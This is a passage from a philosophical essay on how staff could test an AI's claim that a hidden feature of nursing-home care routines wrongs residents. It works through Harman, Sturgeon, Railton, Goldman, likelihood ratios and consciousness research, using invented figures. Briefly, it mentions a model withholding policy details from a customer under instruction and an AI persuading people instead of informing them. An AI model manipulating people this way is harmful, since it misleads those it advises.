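Suppose the AI used the name K for any routine in which the carer opens the left-hand curtain first. It could pass all four of the staff's checks by recognising K in every recording, ignoring changes of wording, ranking routines in a consistent order and predicting its own verdicts. Its claim that K wrongs the residents would still be absurd.

Two models have behaved consistently while following opposite policies. In another situation that Libert and colleagues used, a customer asks a financial company's AI about its data policy. The AI may answer, but its instructions encourage it to send a link instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to hold back 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Both scored about 0.8 out of 1 for coherence, far above the other seven models. If one of these policies is morally better,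 we can't tell which from the coherence scores. The researchers therefore treat coherence as a minimum requirement, and they warn that training models to maximise it might make them rigid.

How much the staff learn from a pass depends on what they were worried about. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI that had correctly identified a moral difference would pass the checks 95 per cent of the time, and one that was making up its answers would pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass would then favour the first possibility over the second by a likelihood ratio of 9.5. But an AI with a stable and morally irrelevant K, such as the curtain, might pass 90 per cent of the time. Against that possibility, the ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so the staff would learn almost nothing from a pass.

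An AI's failure under cross-examination can mislead too, because a sound moral view may contain real conflicts. A nurse who has promised to sit with a dying man may hear another patient call for help. She ought to keep her promise and answer the call, but she can't do both. An AI that told her she had both duties would not be confused. Conflicting duties may both be real, so they don't necessarily reveal a mistake the way contradictory factual claims do.

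Even a ranking that runs in circles can come from reasonable considerations. Suppose three routines differ in dignity, comfort and sleep, and the AI prefers whichever of two routines is better in more of these respects:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Routine 1 | Routine 2 | Routine 3 |
| Comfort | Routine 2 | Routine 3 | Routine 1 |
| Sleep | Routine 3 | Routine 1 | Routine 2 |

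Routine 1 beats routine 2 on dignity and sleep, routine 2 beats routine 3 on dignity and comfort, and routine 3 beats routine 1 on comfort and sleep. The AI has contradicted itself about which routine is best overall and needs a better rule for weighing the three considerations, but it may have judged the routines correctly on each one.

Libert and colleagues partly avoid this problem by increasing only one thing at a time, such as the amount of harm. They don't ask how a model should trade harm against honesty, because people disagree about that. The staff could likewise ask the AI to compare routines that differ only in how much K they have. If its answers contradicted each other, a conflict of values could hardly explain it.

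### When ten copies count as one

If ten copies of the AI all say that a routine wrongs the residents, the staff may have only one witness, though they may feel that they have ten. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explains why by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the subject by polling the followers, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is.

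His argument uses the likelihood ratio. When a second adviser agrees with the first, the combined ratio is:

the first adviser's ratio × (chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both chances in the brackets are 1 and the ratio doesn't change. If a less loyal follower agrees 80 per cent of the time in either case, the bracket is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second opinion strengthens the case only if the second adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when she is wrong.

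Suppose one copy of the AI has an 80 per cent chance of saying that a routine wrongs the residents if it does, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. That verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4. If ten advisers were equally reliable and made independent errors, their agreement that the routine wrongs the residents would have a ratio of 4^10, or about a million. But copies of one AI learned from the same data, so the same mistake is likely to mislead all of them. If each of the other nine would repeat the first copy's verdict 98 per cent of the time, whether it was right or wrong, the ratio for all ten agreeing is still 4.

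Questioning several copies of an AI separately is worthwhile because they would probably contradict one another if the AI were improvising. Their agreement is evidence that the AI has a stable way of answering, but it doesn't count as several independent judgments that the answer is right.

For a real second opinion, the staff need an adviser that could have noticed the first one's mistake. Goldman says a second adviser can do this by reaching the conclusion separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by examining the first adviser's reasons and looking for objections before agreeing. An AI from another developer might do either, but the staff can't assume it does, since it may have learned from much of the same text.

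The staff could measure the second AI's independence with moral distinctions that people understand. They would ask it about genuine distinctions that the first AI had accepted and bogus ones that had fooled the first AI. If the second AI accepted 90 per cent of the genuine ones and 80 per cent of the bogus ones, its agreement would multiply the ratio by only about 1.1, compared with 9 if it accepted just 10 per cent of the bogus ones. The staff would then have to assume that it was equally good at catching the first AI's mistakes about distinctions, like K, that people can't draw.

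## Do moral claims have observable consequences at all?

Blind tests and forecasts can support the AI's descriptive claim that K is real and has effects. Philosophers disagree about whether any observation could count for or against the AI's moral claim. Most of the recent debate goes back to an argument in Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977).

### The proton and the burning cat

Harman accepts that people can test a moral principle against their own judgments. One example is the principle that a doctor should always choose five people alive and one dead over the reverse. It gives the right answer in an emergency room where she can save either one badly injured patient or five others. It gives the wrong answer if she could save five dying patients by cutting up the healthy man in Room 306 for his organs. But this only compares the principle with people's feelings about imagined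 cases. Harman asks whether anyone can also test it against the world, as physicists test their theories.

In his scientific example, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Her thought is evidence for her theory because the best explanation of why she had it includes a real proton. The proton made the trail, and her training led her to recognise it as a proton's. If her training and expectations could have explained the thought just as well without a proton, it would not have been evidence of one.

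Suppose a man turns a corner, sees some children set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain his thought, we may have to assume that the children really are burning a cat and that he has certain moral principles, perhaps from his upbringing. We don't seem to need to assume also that burning the cat really is wrong. Harman concludes that the man's judgment is evidence about the man, but apparently not about any moral fact.

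Physicists need arithmetic to explain what they observe, so their observations support arithmetic indirectly, but Harman could find no explanation that needed a moral principle in the same way. Even if the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong, he argues, their belief that it was wrong would be enough to explain what they did. This difference between physics and ethics doesn't depend on wrongness being invisible, since numbers are also invisible, or on physicists seeing things without interpreting them, since recognising a cat takes concepts too.

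The argument also applies to the nursing home's AI. Suppose it watches a recording and reports that the routine wrongs Mrs Hill. If the AI has passed a good blind test, the staff have reason to include K in their explanation of the report, as the physicist includes the proton. But they seem to need only the AI's training to explain why it calls K a wrong.

### Sturgeon's reply

An older argument, which Viggiano dates to the first half of the twentieth century, was that scientists test their principles by what those principles imply about observations, whereas moral principles have no such implications. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, who replied to Harman in the 1980s, pointed out that scientific principles imply very little by themselves either. Astronomers could not use the law of gravitation to work out where Galle should point his telescope until they had added their records of Uranus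 and several other assumptions.

Moral principles also yield predictions when combined with other assumptions, including moral ones. For example, someone might hold that an act is wrong only if an alternative would have caused less suffering, and that punishing an innocent person is always wrong. Together, these beliefs imply that whenever somebody punishes an innocent person, an alternative would have caused less suffering. That is a claim about the world, and it could be false. If punishing an innocent man was the only way to prevent a deadly riot, at least one of the two beliefs would be false, though the case wouldn't show which.

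Sturgeon also thought that people often, and reasonably, explain events by moral facts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a course handout on his essay, sets out his test. If a moral fact is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened without that fact, and we could have explained it just as well. Sturgeon argued that many moral facts are relevant by this test. Hitler's depravity is relevant because he would never have ordered the Holocaust if he had been a decent man. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the man would not have condemned them.

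This reasoning relies on *supervenience*, the principle, accepted by most philosophers, that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. To imagine that the children did nothing wrong, we therefore have to imagine that they did something different. We can investigate whether a particular person's judgment would then change. A man who hates children might have condemned them whatever they were doing, and in that case the wrongness of their act does not help explain his opinion.

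Harman may instead have been asking what would happen if the fire, the cat's pain and the children's motives all stayed the same and only the wrongness disappeared. The man would surely still judge the act wrong. Sturgeon grants this, but replies that the physicist is in the same position. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails did not indicate protons, she would still have "seen" a proton when she saw the trail, so a test strict enough to exclude moral facts would exclude physical ones too.

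The two cases are less alike than this reply suggests. Physicists have other ways to check what made a trail, such as seeing how a magnet bends the particle's path. Those checks also depend on physics, but they can give results that nobody expected or wanted. A person who doubts whether cruelty is wrong can consult other moral judgments, but has no instrument to check with.

### Does the wrongness do any of the work?

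Sturgeon's test is also too easy to pass. Suppose a party at two in the morning breaks a town's noise rules and wakes a baby next door. If the party had kept to the rules, it would have been quieter and the baby would have slept. By Sturgeon's test, breaking the rules is therefore relevant to the baby's waking. But the noise woke the baby, and would have done so even in a town with no such rules.

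Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the same objection to moral judgments. In their example, Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. Once we know she did, her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Sturgeon expected a similar reply from Harman, who would say that Hitler's desires explain what he did without any mention of depravity.

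Taken strictly, the objection would also rule out much of science. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of valence, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form. Atomic physics can explain each bond without mentioning valence, but chemists still treat valence as explanatory. It is part of a theory that makes sense of a huge number of reactions. A moral property could have a similar place in a theory if it helped people explain or predict things they would otherwise find hard to connect.

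Harman doubts that any moral property helps explain what we observe in the way colour does. Saying that a cloth looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue is much simpler than describing how its surface reflects each wavelength. He could not think of a case in which mentioning what is actually wrong gives a better explanation than mentioning what somebody believes is wrong.

Moral words may still be useful when many different causes would have had the same effect. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a *programme explanation*. We can say that a flask cracked because the water in it was boiling without knowing which molecules broke the glass. The injustices that workers suffered may explain the Russian Revolution of 1917 even if nobody can say which grievance was decisive. K might work the same way. If it covered a hundred small features of care that all disturb sleep, the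 AI could forecast better with K than the staff could with any short list of features.

But that kind of success would not show that K was a moral fact. The philosopher Neil Sinclair argues that we cannot use moral explanations, understood as programme explanations, to decide between expressivism and its rivals. *Expressivism* is the view that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. An expressivist can also say that injustice caused the revolution, since the explanation works as long as the word "injustice" picks out the right grievances.

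Harman's argument also has a weakness, because an observation can be evidence of a fact that doesn't explain it. Dark clouds this afternoon are evidence that it will rain tonight, although tonight's rain doesn't explain the clouds. We trust the clouds because we have often seen rain follow them. Distress could be evidence of wrongdoing in the same way, even if wrongness causes nothing. But nobody can observe wrongness separately and check how often distress goes with it, so anyone who treats distress as a sign of wrongdoing is already relying on a moral belief about how the two are connected.

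### Railton and Boyd: moral facts as facts about people

*Ethical naturalists* hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can study much as they study health or economics. Harman allowed that this view could be right. The average American isn't a real person, but we can learn about her by studying real Americans, because facts about her consist of facts about them. If wrongness likewise consisted of facts about people's interests, evidence about those interests would be evidence about wrongness.

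Railton begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with perfect reasoning and complete information about himself and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so for Railton they are good for Lonnie even if he doesn't want them.

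This has consequences that others can see. Tad, who is equally ill but wants clear liquids and drinks them, perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Lonnie may even learn what is good for him without understanding why. If he happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better the next day, he may want it the next time he is ill.

Railton then defines what is morally right as what it would be rational to approve if everyone's interests counted equally and all the relevant facts were known. He predicts that a society that neglects some groups' interests will tend to produce unrest. The unrest may not appear if the neglected group is scattered or has grown up accepting its position, or if the authorities are brutal enough. But it can begin before anyone thinks the society is unjust, because people may lose morale or stop respecting authority first. If so, the injustice itself helps explain how the unrest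 began, since nobody yet believed they were being treated unfairly.

A claim about what ought to be can explain an event if we read the "ought" as stating what some purpose requires. Railton's example is saying that a roof collapsed because the rafters ought to have been thicker. This may sound odd, but it can be taken to mean that if a roof of that design is to hold that much snow, it needs thicker rafters. The explanation works because everyone knows what roofs are for. In the same way, "the landowners ought to have treated the peasants better" could mean that treating them better was necessary if everyone's interests were to count equally.

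On this account, the moral fact and the social fact are the same, so we can predict the same consequences from either. But people can accept the prediction without accepting the definition. A landowner who thinks that peasants matter less than he does can still expect them to revolt if he starves them. Their revolt would confirm his belief that neglecting people's interests causes trouble, but it would not give him a reason to think that their interests matter as much as his.

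Railton acknowledges this limit. He describes a knave who knows which institutions are just and uses that knowledge in his schemes, yet asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton also says nobody can prove his definitions and that his account of history is too general to favour them over close rivals, such as a theory that measures what is good for people by pleasure. He can only show that the definitions are useful and fit the way people use moral words.

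Railton's prediction about unrest is also of little use to the nursing home, because it depends on people being able to resist. He notes that children and future generations can't organise on their own behalf and depend on others who care about them. People with advanced dementia are in much the same position. A routine could neglect their interests for years without provoking protest, so the absence of protest would not be good evidence that K was harmless.

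The version of naturalism that Richard Boyd defends in *How to Be a Moral Realist* suggests a more useful test. Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of properties that tend to occur together and support one another. Biologists similarly recognise tigers by a set of traits, such as stripes, claws and a diet of meat, though a particular tiger may lack one of them. For humans, the cluster includes things that meet important needs, such as health and friendship. Friends help a sick person recover, for example, and good health makes it easier to keep friends.

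If K damaged something in this cluster, the harm should spread to the rest of it. Residents on K-routines might sleep worse, eat less and be less at ease with their carers. A forecast of all three effects would be harder to get right by chance than a forecast about sleep alone. But a person could agree that the things in the cluster go together and still ask why anyone ought to promote them.

### Did slavery end partly because it was unjust?

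Joshua Cohen's *The arc of the moral universe* (1997) is one of the best-known attempts to explain a historical event by a moral fact. As the philosopher Michael Blake summarises it in a 2012 review, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, the argument is that slavery was unjust because it worked against enslaved people's material well-being, autonomy and dignity. This conflict with their interests also weakened slavery, because it led enslaved people to resist at great cost to their owners and led others to oppose slavery on moral grounds. Cohen concludes that slavery's injustice is part of the reason it ended.

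The resistance of enslaved people does not clearly require a moral explanation. To predict it, we need to know that owners beat them, overworked them and held them by force. People also resist treatment that most of us consider just. A murderer may try to escape from prison even if he had a fair trial and his guards treat him decently. The desire to escape harm and confinement can therefore explain resistance whether or not the treatment is unjust.

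Moral opposition to slavery is a better case for Cohen, because the abolitionists may have campaigned against slavery after recognising that it was unjust. Harman could reply, as he did about the children and the cat, that their belief that slavery was unjust is enough to explain the campaign. Cohen's defenders would have to show that the abolitionists held this belief because it was true, not just because of their upbringing or religion. The abolitionists may have held it because it was true, but the end of slavery doesn't prove that they did.

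Even if Cohen is right about slavery, his argument may not help predict anything else. Blake thinks people are so good at explaining injustice away that an institution's injustice is almost no guide to how long it will survive. He considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, but sees no sign that its injustice is bringing it to an end. He also points out that many of the worst features of slavery returned in the American South under the Jim Crow segregation laws.

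Other evidence supports his caution. Railton notes that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition who appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the way slavery became unacceptable suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable. Cohen also explained the end of slavery after it had happened, so his argument is more like an AI fitting K to old sleep records than like Pasteur's public prediction about the sheep.

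### From "is" to "ought" and back

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Facts about Mrs Hill's sleep do not by themselves imply that the staff ought to change her routine. The staff also need a bridge premise, such as "avoidable distress is bad".

The gap also exists in the other direction. The statement "K wrongs the residents" does not imply anything about how they will sleep. To derive a prediction, the AI needs a premise about what wronging people does to them:

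1. Variant 6 has K, and K wrongs Mrs Hill.
2. Wronging residents distresses them.
3. Distressed residents wake more often.
4. So if Mrs Hill moves to variant 6, she will wake more often.

The argument depends on the second line, which is not always true. If a carer steals a ring that Mrs Hill has forgotten, the theft wrongs her without distressing her. So if she sleeps soundly in variant 6, the AI can give up the second line and keep its claim about K.

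The staff could test the second line on wrongs that everyone recognises, by checking old records to see whether residents slept worse after a carer shouted at them or handled them roughly. But the residents may have slept badly because they noticed what the carer did, so the records would be weak evidence about K, which no human can notice.

If Mrs Hill wakes more often, the staff can't simply reverse the argument and conclude that she is being wronged. They would need a different premise, that causing avoidable distress wrongs a resident. Many people would accept this more readily than the second line, and it has different exceptions. The premise needs the word "avoidable" because a necessary injection may distress a resident without wronging her.

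Some bridge premises are less controversial, but they yield weaker predictions. By supervenience, if variant 6 wrongs Mrs Hill and variant 5 does not, they must differ in some non-moral way. Many philosophers also hold that if people ought to do something, they can do it. If that is true and every possible routine has K, the AI must be wrong that the staff ought to avoid K. But a bogus K, such as the colour of the carer's socks, could meet both conditions, because the variants could differ in it and the staff could easily avoid it.

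Philosophers disagree about how serious Hume's gap is. A. J. Ayer wrote that people can argue about a moral question only if they presuppose some system of values. Railton replies that the same is true of scientific questions, because logic alone can't force people to accept a theory if they don't care about the aims of science. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks science needs no values. But Pasteur and Rossignol shared the values they needed to settle their dispute, whereas the staff may share no value that would settle whether K is wrong in itself.

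Naturalists also point out that two different ideas can refer to the same thing. A person who knows no chemistry can agree that a glass contains H₂O and still sensibly wonder whether it contains water, even though water is H₂O. Harman uses this example against the *open question argument*, which holds that wrongness can't be a natural property because, whatever natural property an act has, we can still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. Wrongness could turn out to be a natural property, just as water turned out to be H₂O. However, chemists could analyse samples that everyone already agreed were water. People have no agreed examples of wrongs that they can't perceive, so they can't check in the same way whether K is one.

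### What K could predict on each view of morality

What the staff should look for depends partly on what would make the AI's moral claim true:

| View | What "K wrongs the residents" amounts to | What the staff could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | K damages the residents' interests | Worse sleep, appetite or mood on K-routines |
| Informed endorsement | The residents would reject K if they understood it | People turning against K-routines as they learn more |
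| Non-naturalism | K has a moral property that is not part of nature | Some non-moral difference between the routines |
| Expressivism | The speaker expresses opposition to K | Whether the AI's choices fit its stated opposition |

These views overlap. Naturalism comes closest to giving the staff an ordinary test, but only if the AI says in advance which interests K damages. If it can add another interest whenever a prediction fails, the staff can never show that it was wrong.

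*Informed endorsement* is the idea that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they were better informed. On one version, an *ideal observer* theory, wrong acts are those that an ideally informed and impartial observer would condemn, much as yellow things are those that look yellow to people with normal eyesight in ordinary light. Railton uses a similar idea, but he thinks that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that what Lonnie-Plus would want is evidence of this.

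On either version, the AI can predict how people would respond to information. These predictions are especially useful if K doesn't affect the residents' sleep or health, because people might still object to K once they knew enough. But nobody can be fully informed about a property that no human can grasp.

Railton suggests a partial solution. A large change in someone's beliefs might be made up of many small ones, and if their order doesn't matter, the small changes may indicate where full information would lead. The staff could recruit people in the early stages of dementia, who may one day need this kind of care, and give them facts about the routines a few at a time, in different orders. After each stage, the staff would ask the volunteers which routine they would want for themselves later. The AI would predict that the number rejecting the K-routines would rise with each stage. If the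 volunteers reached different conclusions depending on the order, there might be no stable informed preference to discover.

The AI should not be the only one to choose the facts, because it might persuade the volunteers without informing them. As a control, the testers could invent a meaningless property and ask the AI to make an equally strong case against it. If the volunteers rejected that property too, their rejection of K would be evidence of the AI's skill at persuasion.

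Information can also change what people want for themselves, so Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie in Lonnie's situation, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. A volunteer might hate a routine because it offers little privacy, although Mrs Hill no longer minds this. Even a perfectly informed preference may not be a moral guide. Railton accepts that some people could have a real interest in things others find repulsive. If every volunteer rejected K, the staff would still need the bridge premise that it is wrong to treat people in ways they would reject if they understood.

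*Non-naturalists* believe that moral facts exist but are not part of nature. *Moral Realism* (2014), an overview from the University of North Carolina, explains that some realists consider rational intuition essential to moral knowledge, while others think people can discover moral facts by studying the world. A non-naturalist can still use observations. If she intuits that causing avoidable distress is wrong, then evidence that K causes such distress is evidence that K is wrong. To test the claim that K is wrong in itself, she could predict that anyone with sound moral intuition who understood K would object to it. But only AI systems could take that test, and the staff would first have to know whether an AI's moral intuitions were sound.

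If expressivism is right, the AI's statement about K doesn't describe anything that observations could confirm, but it may still imply something about the AI. As Railton says, we would not believe someone who claimed to value honesty but never showed the slightest urge to be honest. The staff could check whether the AI avoids K when it plans residents' care, even when another routine would score better on the measures it has learned to improve. This might show that the AI's opposition to K is stable, but not that the staff should share it.

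The staff don't have to choose between these views before they test K. But when the AI lists its auxiliary assumptions, it should include its bridge premise, and before the staff see any results, they should say whether they accept that premise. Otherwise the AI could predict that K will distress the residents, find that the residents are sleeping soundly, and say that K is the kind of wrong that people never feel.

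## How much does a confirmed prediction support the moral claim?

Suppose the staff have agreed on a bridge premise, and 18 of the AI's 20 predictions about K have come true. Scored against the control, that result has a likelihood ratio of about 92 in favour of K's having an effect. The staff still have to decide how far it should change their minds about whether K wrongs anyone. On two assumptions, the result can't make the moral claim more probable than it would be if the staff were certain that K was real and had the effect.

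### A ceiling on the moral claim

It is easiest to see why with an effect that nobody cares about. Suppose the AI predicts that residents on K-routines will spend more of the night on their left side, and the doctors agree that this does them neither good nor harm. Let *D* be the descriptive claim that K is a real difference and has this effect. Let *M* be the moral claim that K wrongs the residents, and *E* the evidence, the 18 hits and 2 misses. P(M|E) means the probability of M given E. The argument has three steps:

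1. Assume that M requires D, so that K can't wrong the residents unless D is true. Then P(M|E) is the same as the probability, given E, that M and D are both true.
2. By the ordinary rules of probability, that equals P(D|E) × P(M|D and E). In the same way, if 60 per cent of a town's houses have a garden and half of those gardens have a pond, 30 per cent of the houses have a garden with a pond.
3. Assume that E bears on M only through D, so that someone who already knew D was true would learn nothing more about M from the test. Then P(M|D and E) is just P(M|D).

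Together, these steps give:

P(M|E) = P(M|D) × P(D|E)

Since P(D|E) can't be more than 1, P(M|E) can't be more than P(M|D), however many predictions succeed.

Suppose the staff initially give D a probability of 0.1 and think there is a 0.3 chance that K wrongs the residents if D is true. The probability of M is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. The test multiplies the odds of D, which were 1 to 9, by 92. The new odds are 92 to 9, a probability of about 0.91, and the probability of M rises to 0.3 × 0.91, or about 0.27.

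A rise from 3 to 27 per cent is large, and it might well persuade the staff to take K more seriously. But further tests of this kind can add little. A second test with an equally good score would raise D to 99.9 per cent and M to just under 30, a gain of less than 3 points. If a moral argument instead persuaded the staff to raise P(M|D) from 0.3 to 0.4, M would rise to 36 per cent without any new data. More successes can't raise M above 30 per cent while P(M|D) stays at 0.3, because the predictions would come true just as often if K was real and harmless.

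### When K causes distress

Now suppose the AI predicted that the residents would wake in distress, and the same number of predictions came true. D is now the claim that K is real and causes this distress, and its probability again rises from 0.1 to 0.91. The staff are 95 per cent sure that K matters if it causes such distress. The probability that K matters because of its effects therefore rises from 0.095 to 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.87.

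The table shows how the two cases differ as the evidence gets stronger:

| Likelihood ratio for D | Probability of D | K wrongs the residents (neutral effect) | K matters because it causes distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 92 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

The distress gives no such support to the claim that K matters in itself. The staff's 95 per cent was a judgment about distress, and they would have given the same figure if a noisy boiler had caused it. If they still think that a real K has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong in itself, the probability of that claim still cannot exceed 30 per cent.

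The staff would have to act differently on the two claims. If K matters only because it wakes the residents, anything that let them sleep peacefully through the night would solve the problem, but if K wrongs them in itself, it would still wrong them even if they slept well. An announcement that "K is probably wrong" would hide this difference, because nearly all of that probability would come from the distress.

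The 0.87 figure also assumes that the test detected distress, but bedside sensors record only waking. If the staff are 80 per cent sure that the extra waking is a sign of distress, the probability drops to 0.91 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.69, leaving aside the chance that K distresses residents without waking them. Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that evidence supports each claim in such a chain less than the one before it, provided that the evidence bears on each later claim only through the one before and that no claim logically implies its neighbour. The result holds on all 13 measures of support they list. In one of their examples, a man says he saw a miracle. His report makes it somewhat more likely that the miracle happened, and a miracle would make it more likely that God exists, but the report is weaker evidence for God than for the miracle.

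### What happens if an assumption fails

The first assumption, that M requires D, is doubtful for the claim that K matters in itself, because a routine could wrong the residents without affecting which side they sleep on. Suppose the staff think that if D is false, there is still a 2 per cent chance that K wrongs the residents. The test then raises the probability of M from 4.8 to 27.5 per cent, and the ceiling is still 30 per cent. The probability could exceed that ceiling only if M were more probable without D than with it.

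But a failed test now counts less against M. If the residents turned out to sleep on either side equally often, D would be false and the probability of M would fall to 2 per cent rather than to zero.

The second assumption fails if the results contain information about M that D leaves out. For example, the testers might notice residents flinching during K-routines. If that raised P(M|D and E) from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of M would reach 46 per cent, well above the old ceiling. The AI's success might also make the staff trust its moral judgments more, but only if they have some reason to think that good forecasters are good moral judges.

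Extra information can also lower the probability of M. If the residents hummed contentedly throughout the K-routines, the test could make D more probable and M less probable. Roche and Shogenji show with playing cards that this is possible. Learning that a card is a heart doubles the chance that it is a red jack, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 13. Learning that a card is a red jack doubles the chance that it is a diamond, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. But a heart can't be a diamond, so learning that the card is a heart rules out a diamond even though it makes a red jack more probable.

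Even if both assumptions hold, the staff cannot learn from the test whether P(M|D) should be 0.3. Suppose one nurse puts it at 0.05 and another at 0.8. Before the test, both doubted that K was real, so they gave M probabilities of 0.5 and 8 per cent and may hardly have noticed that they disagreed. After seeing the same results, they agree about D but give M probabilities of about 5 and 73 per cent. The gap between them has grown from under 8 points to 68.

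### Adding a claim that does no work

Philosophers of science call the general difficulty here the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*, which Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*. On a simple view of evidence, a claim gains support whenever it implies something that people then observe. When Galle saw Neptune, he found evidence that there was a planet beyond Uranus. The simple view has the odd result that he also found evidence that there was a planet beyond Uranus *and* that Shakespeare wrote his own plays, because the longer claim implies everything the shorter one does.

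Bayes' rule does not remove the problem. Hawthorne and Fitelson count an addition to a claim as irrelevant if it doesn't change the probability of the evidence given the original claim. They prove that evidence supporting the original claim also raises the probability of the longer claim formed by tacking on an irrelevant addition, though on two common measures it supports the longer claim less than the original.

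Since M requires D, M amounts to D with a moral addition, and the results apply to K directly. The first measure is the rise in probability. M's rise equals D's rise times the chance that the moral addition is true if D is. D rose by 81 points, so M rose by 0.3 times that, or 24 points. The second measure is the likelihood ratio, which was 92 for D but is only about 12 for M. It is lower for M because "M is false" includes the possibility that K is real and harmless, in which case the predictions would also have come true.

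The difference doesn't show up in a third measure, the ratio of the new probability to the old, because the test made both D and M about nine times as probable as before. The AI's developer could truthfully announce that the moral claim was now nine times as likely to be true. But suppose the staff had also given a 10 per cent chance that K, if real, was *good* for the residents. The probability of that claim would have risen from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, so the developer could have truthfully announced the same thing about it.

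Adding a claim to a hypothesis can leave its predictions unchanged even if the two are related. Hawthorne and Fitelson give the example of a coin tossed twice. Whether the coin is fair affects the chance that the second toss will be heads. But if we assume the coin is fair, a claim about the second toss doesn't change what we expect of the first. Similarly, a real K may be more likely to wrong people than an imaginary one, yet the claim that it wrongs them may add nothing to the AI's predictions.

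*Irrelevant conjunction*, a later paper, describes a more troublesome version of the problem, which arises when the evidence counts against a claim. If only 15 of the 20 predictions had come true, the likelihood ratio would have been about 0.43, and D would have dropped from 10 per cent to 4.5 and M from 3 per cent to 1.4. Both would have lost the same proportion of their probability, but M, the longer claim, would have lost fewer percentage points, as if adding an untested moral claim had protected it.

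### Is the moral part idle?

The staff can check this by removing the statement that K is wrong from the AI's reasoning and seeing whether its predictions change. If they don't, the statement plays no part in them. Without it, the AI would still predict that residents will sleep on their left side, and it would predict the same if it said that K was a kindness.

The moral claim contributes to the prediction if the AI predicts extra waking on the ground that wronging people tends to distress them. Suppose a blind test has convinced the staff that K is real, but they know nothing about its effects. They think there is a 60 per cent chance of extra waking if K wrongs the residents and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the residents wake more often, the likelihood ratio for the moral claim is 3, and its probability rises from 30 per cent to 56 per cent.

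That figure is above 30 per cent because the waking now supports the moral claim in a way that K's merely being real does not. But the support is only as strong as the premise that wronged residents tend to be distressed. It also disappears when the moral claim is compared with the non-moral claim that K distresses the residents, because someone who held that claim would have predicted the waking at least as confidently.

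The testers could look for this by adding a run to their forecasting experiment. They would give the system the list of K-variants and also tell it that K is said to wrong the residents. If its forecasts don't improve, the moral claim didn't help the system predict. If they do improve, the system may just have taken "wrongs" as a hint about distress, so the testers should do another run with "distresses" in its place.

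A naturalist like Railton, who defines wrongness in terms of people's interests, could object that the moral claim adds nothing to D. On that definition, P(M|D) is close to 1 as long as D describes the right damage, so the ceiling hardly matters. But testing K's effects doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the definition.

### A hidden property that scientists have tested

Consciousness is the closest real example. Many people think it matters morally whether a creature has experiences, such as pain, because a creature without any could not suffer. But nobody can directly observe another creature's experiences, so scientists test theories of consciousness by checking their predictions about things that can be observed, usually brain activity.

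The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed one theory, *integrated information theory* (IIT), in 2004. As The Conversation explains, IIT identifies consciousness with the amount of integrated information in a system, which is roughly the information in the whole beyond that in its parts. Tononi and his colleagues expect to find the most integrated information towards the back of the human brain. According to a rival theory, *global neuronal workspace theory* (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts it widely. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast.

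The Cogitate Consortium tested the two theories against each other in an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including Tononi and the GNWT theorist Stanislas Dehaene, published the plan in February 2023 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The researchers announced their first results that June at a conference in New York. Bayne (2023) describes them as inconclusive. The full study appeared in *Nature* two years later.

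*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 256 people. They looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for half a second, one second or a second and a half, and watched for particular targets, such as one person's face. The researchers measured brain activity by magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people and by magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

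They tested three main predictions:

| Question | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back, with nothing to gain from adding the front | The front must hold it too | Both areas held the category, but the front showed little or no sign of which way a face was turned |
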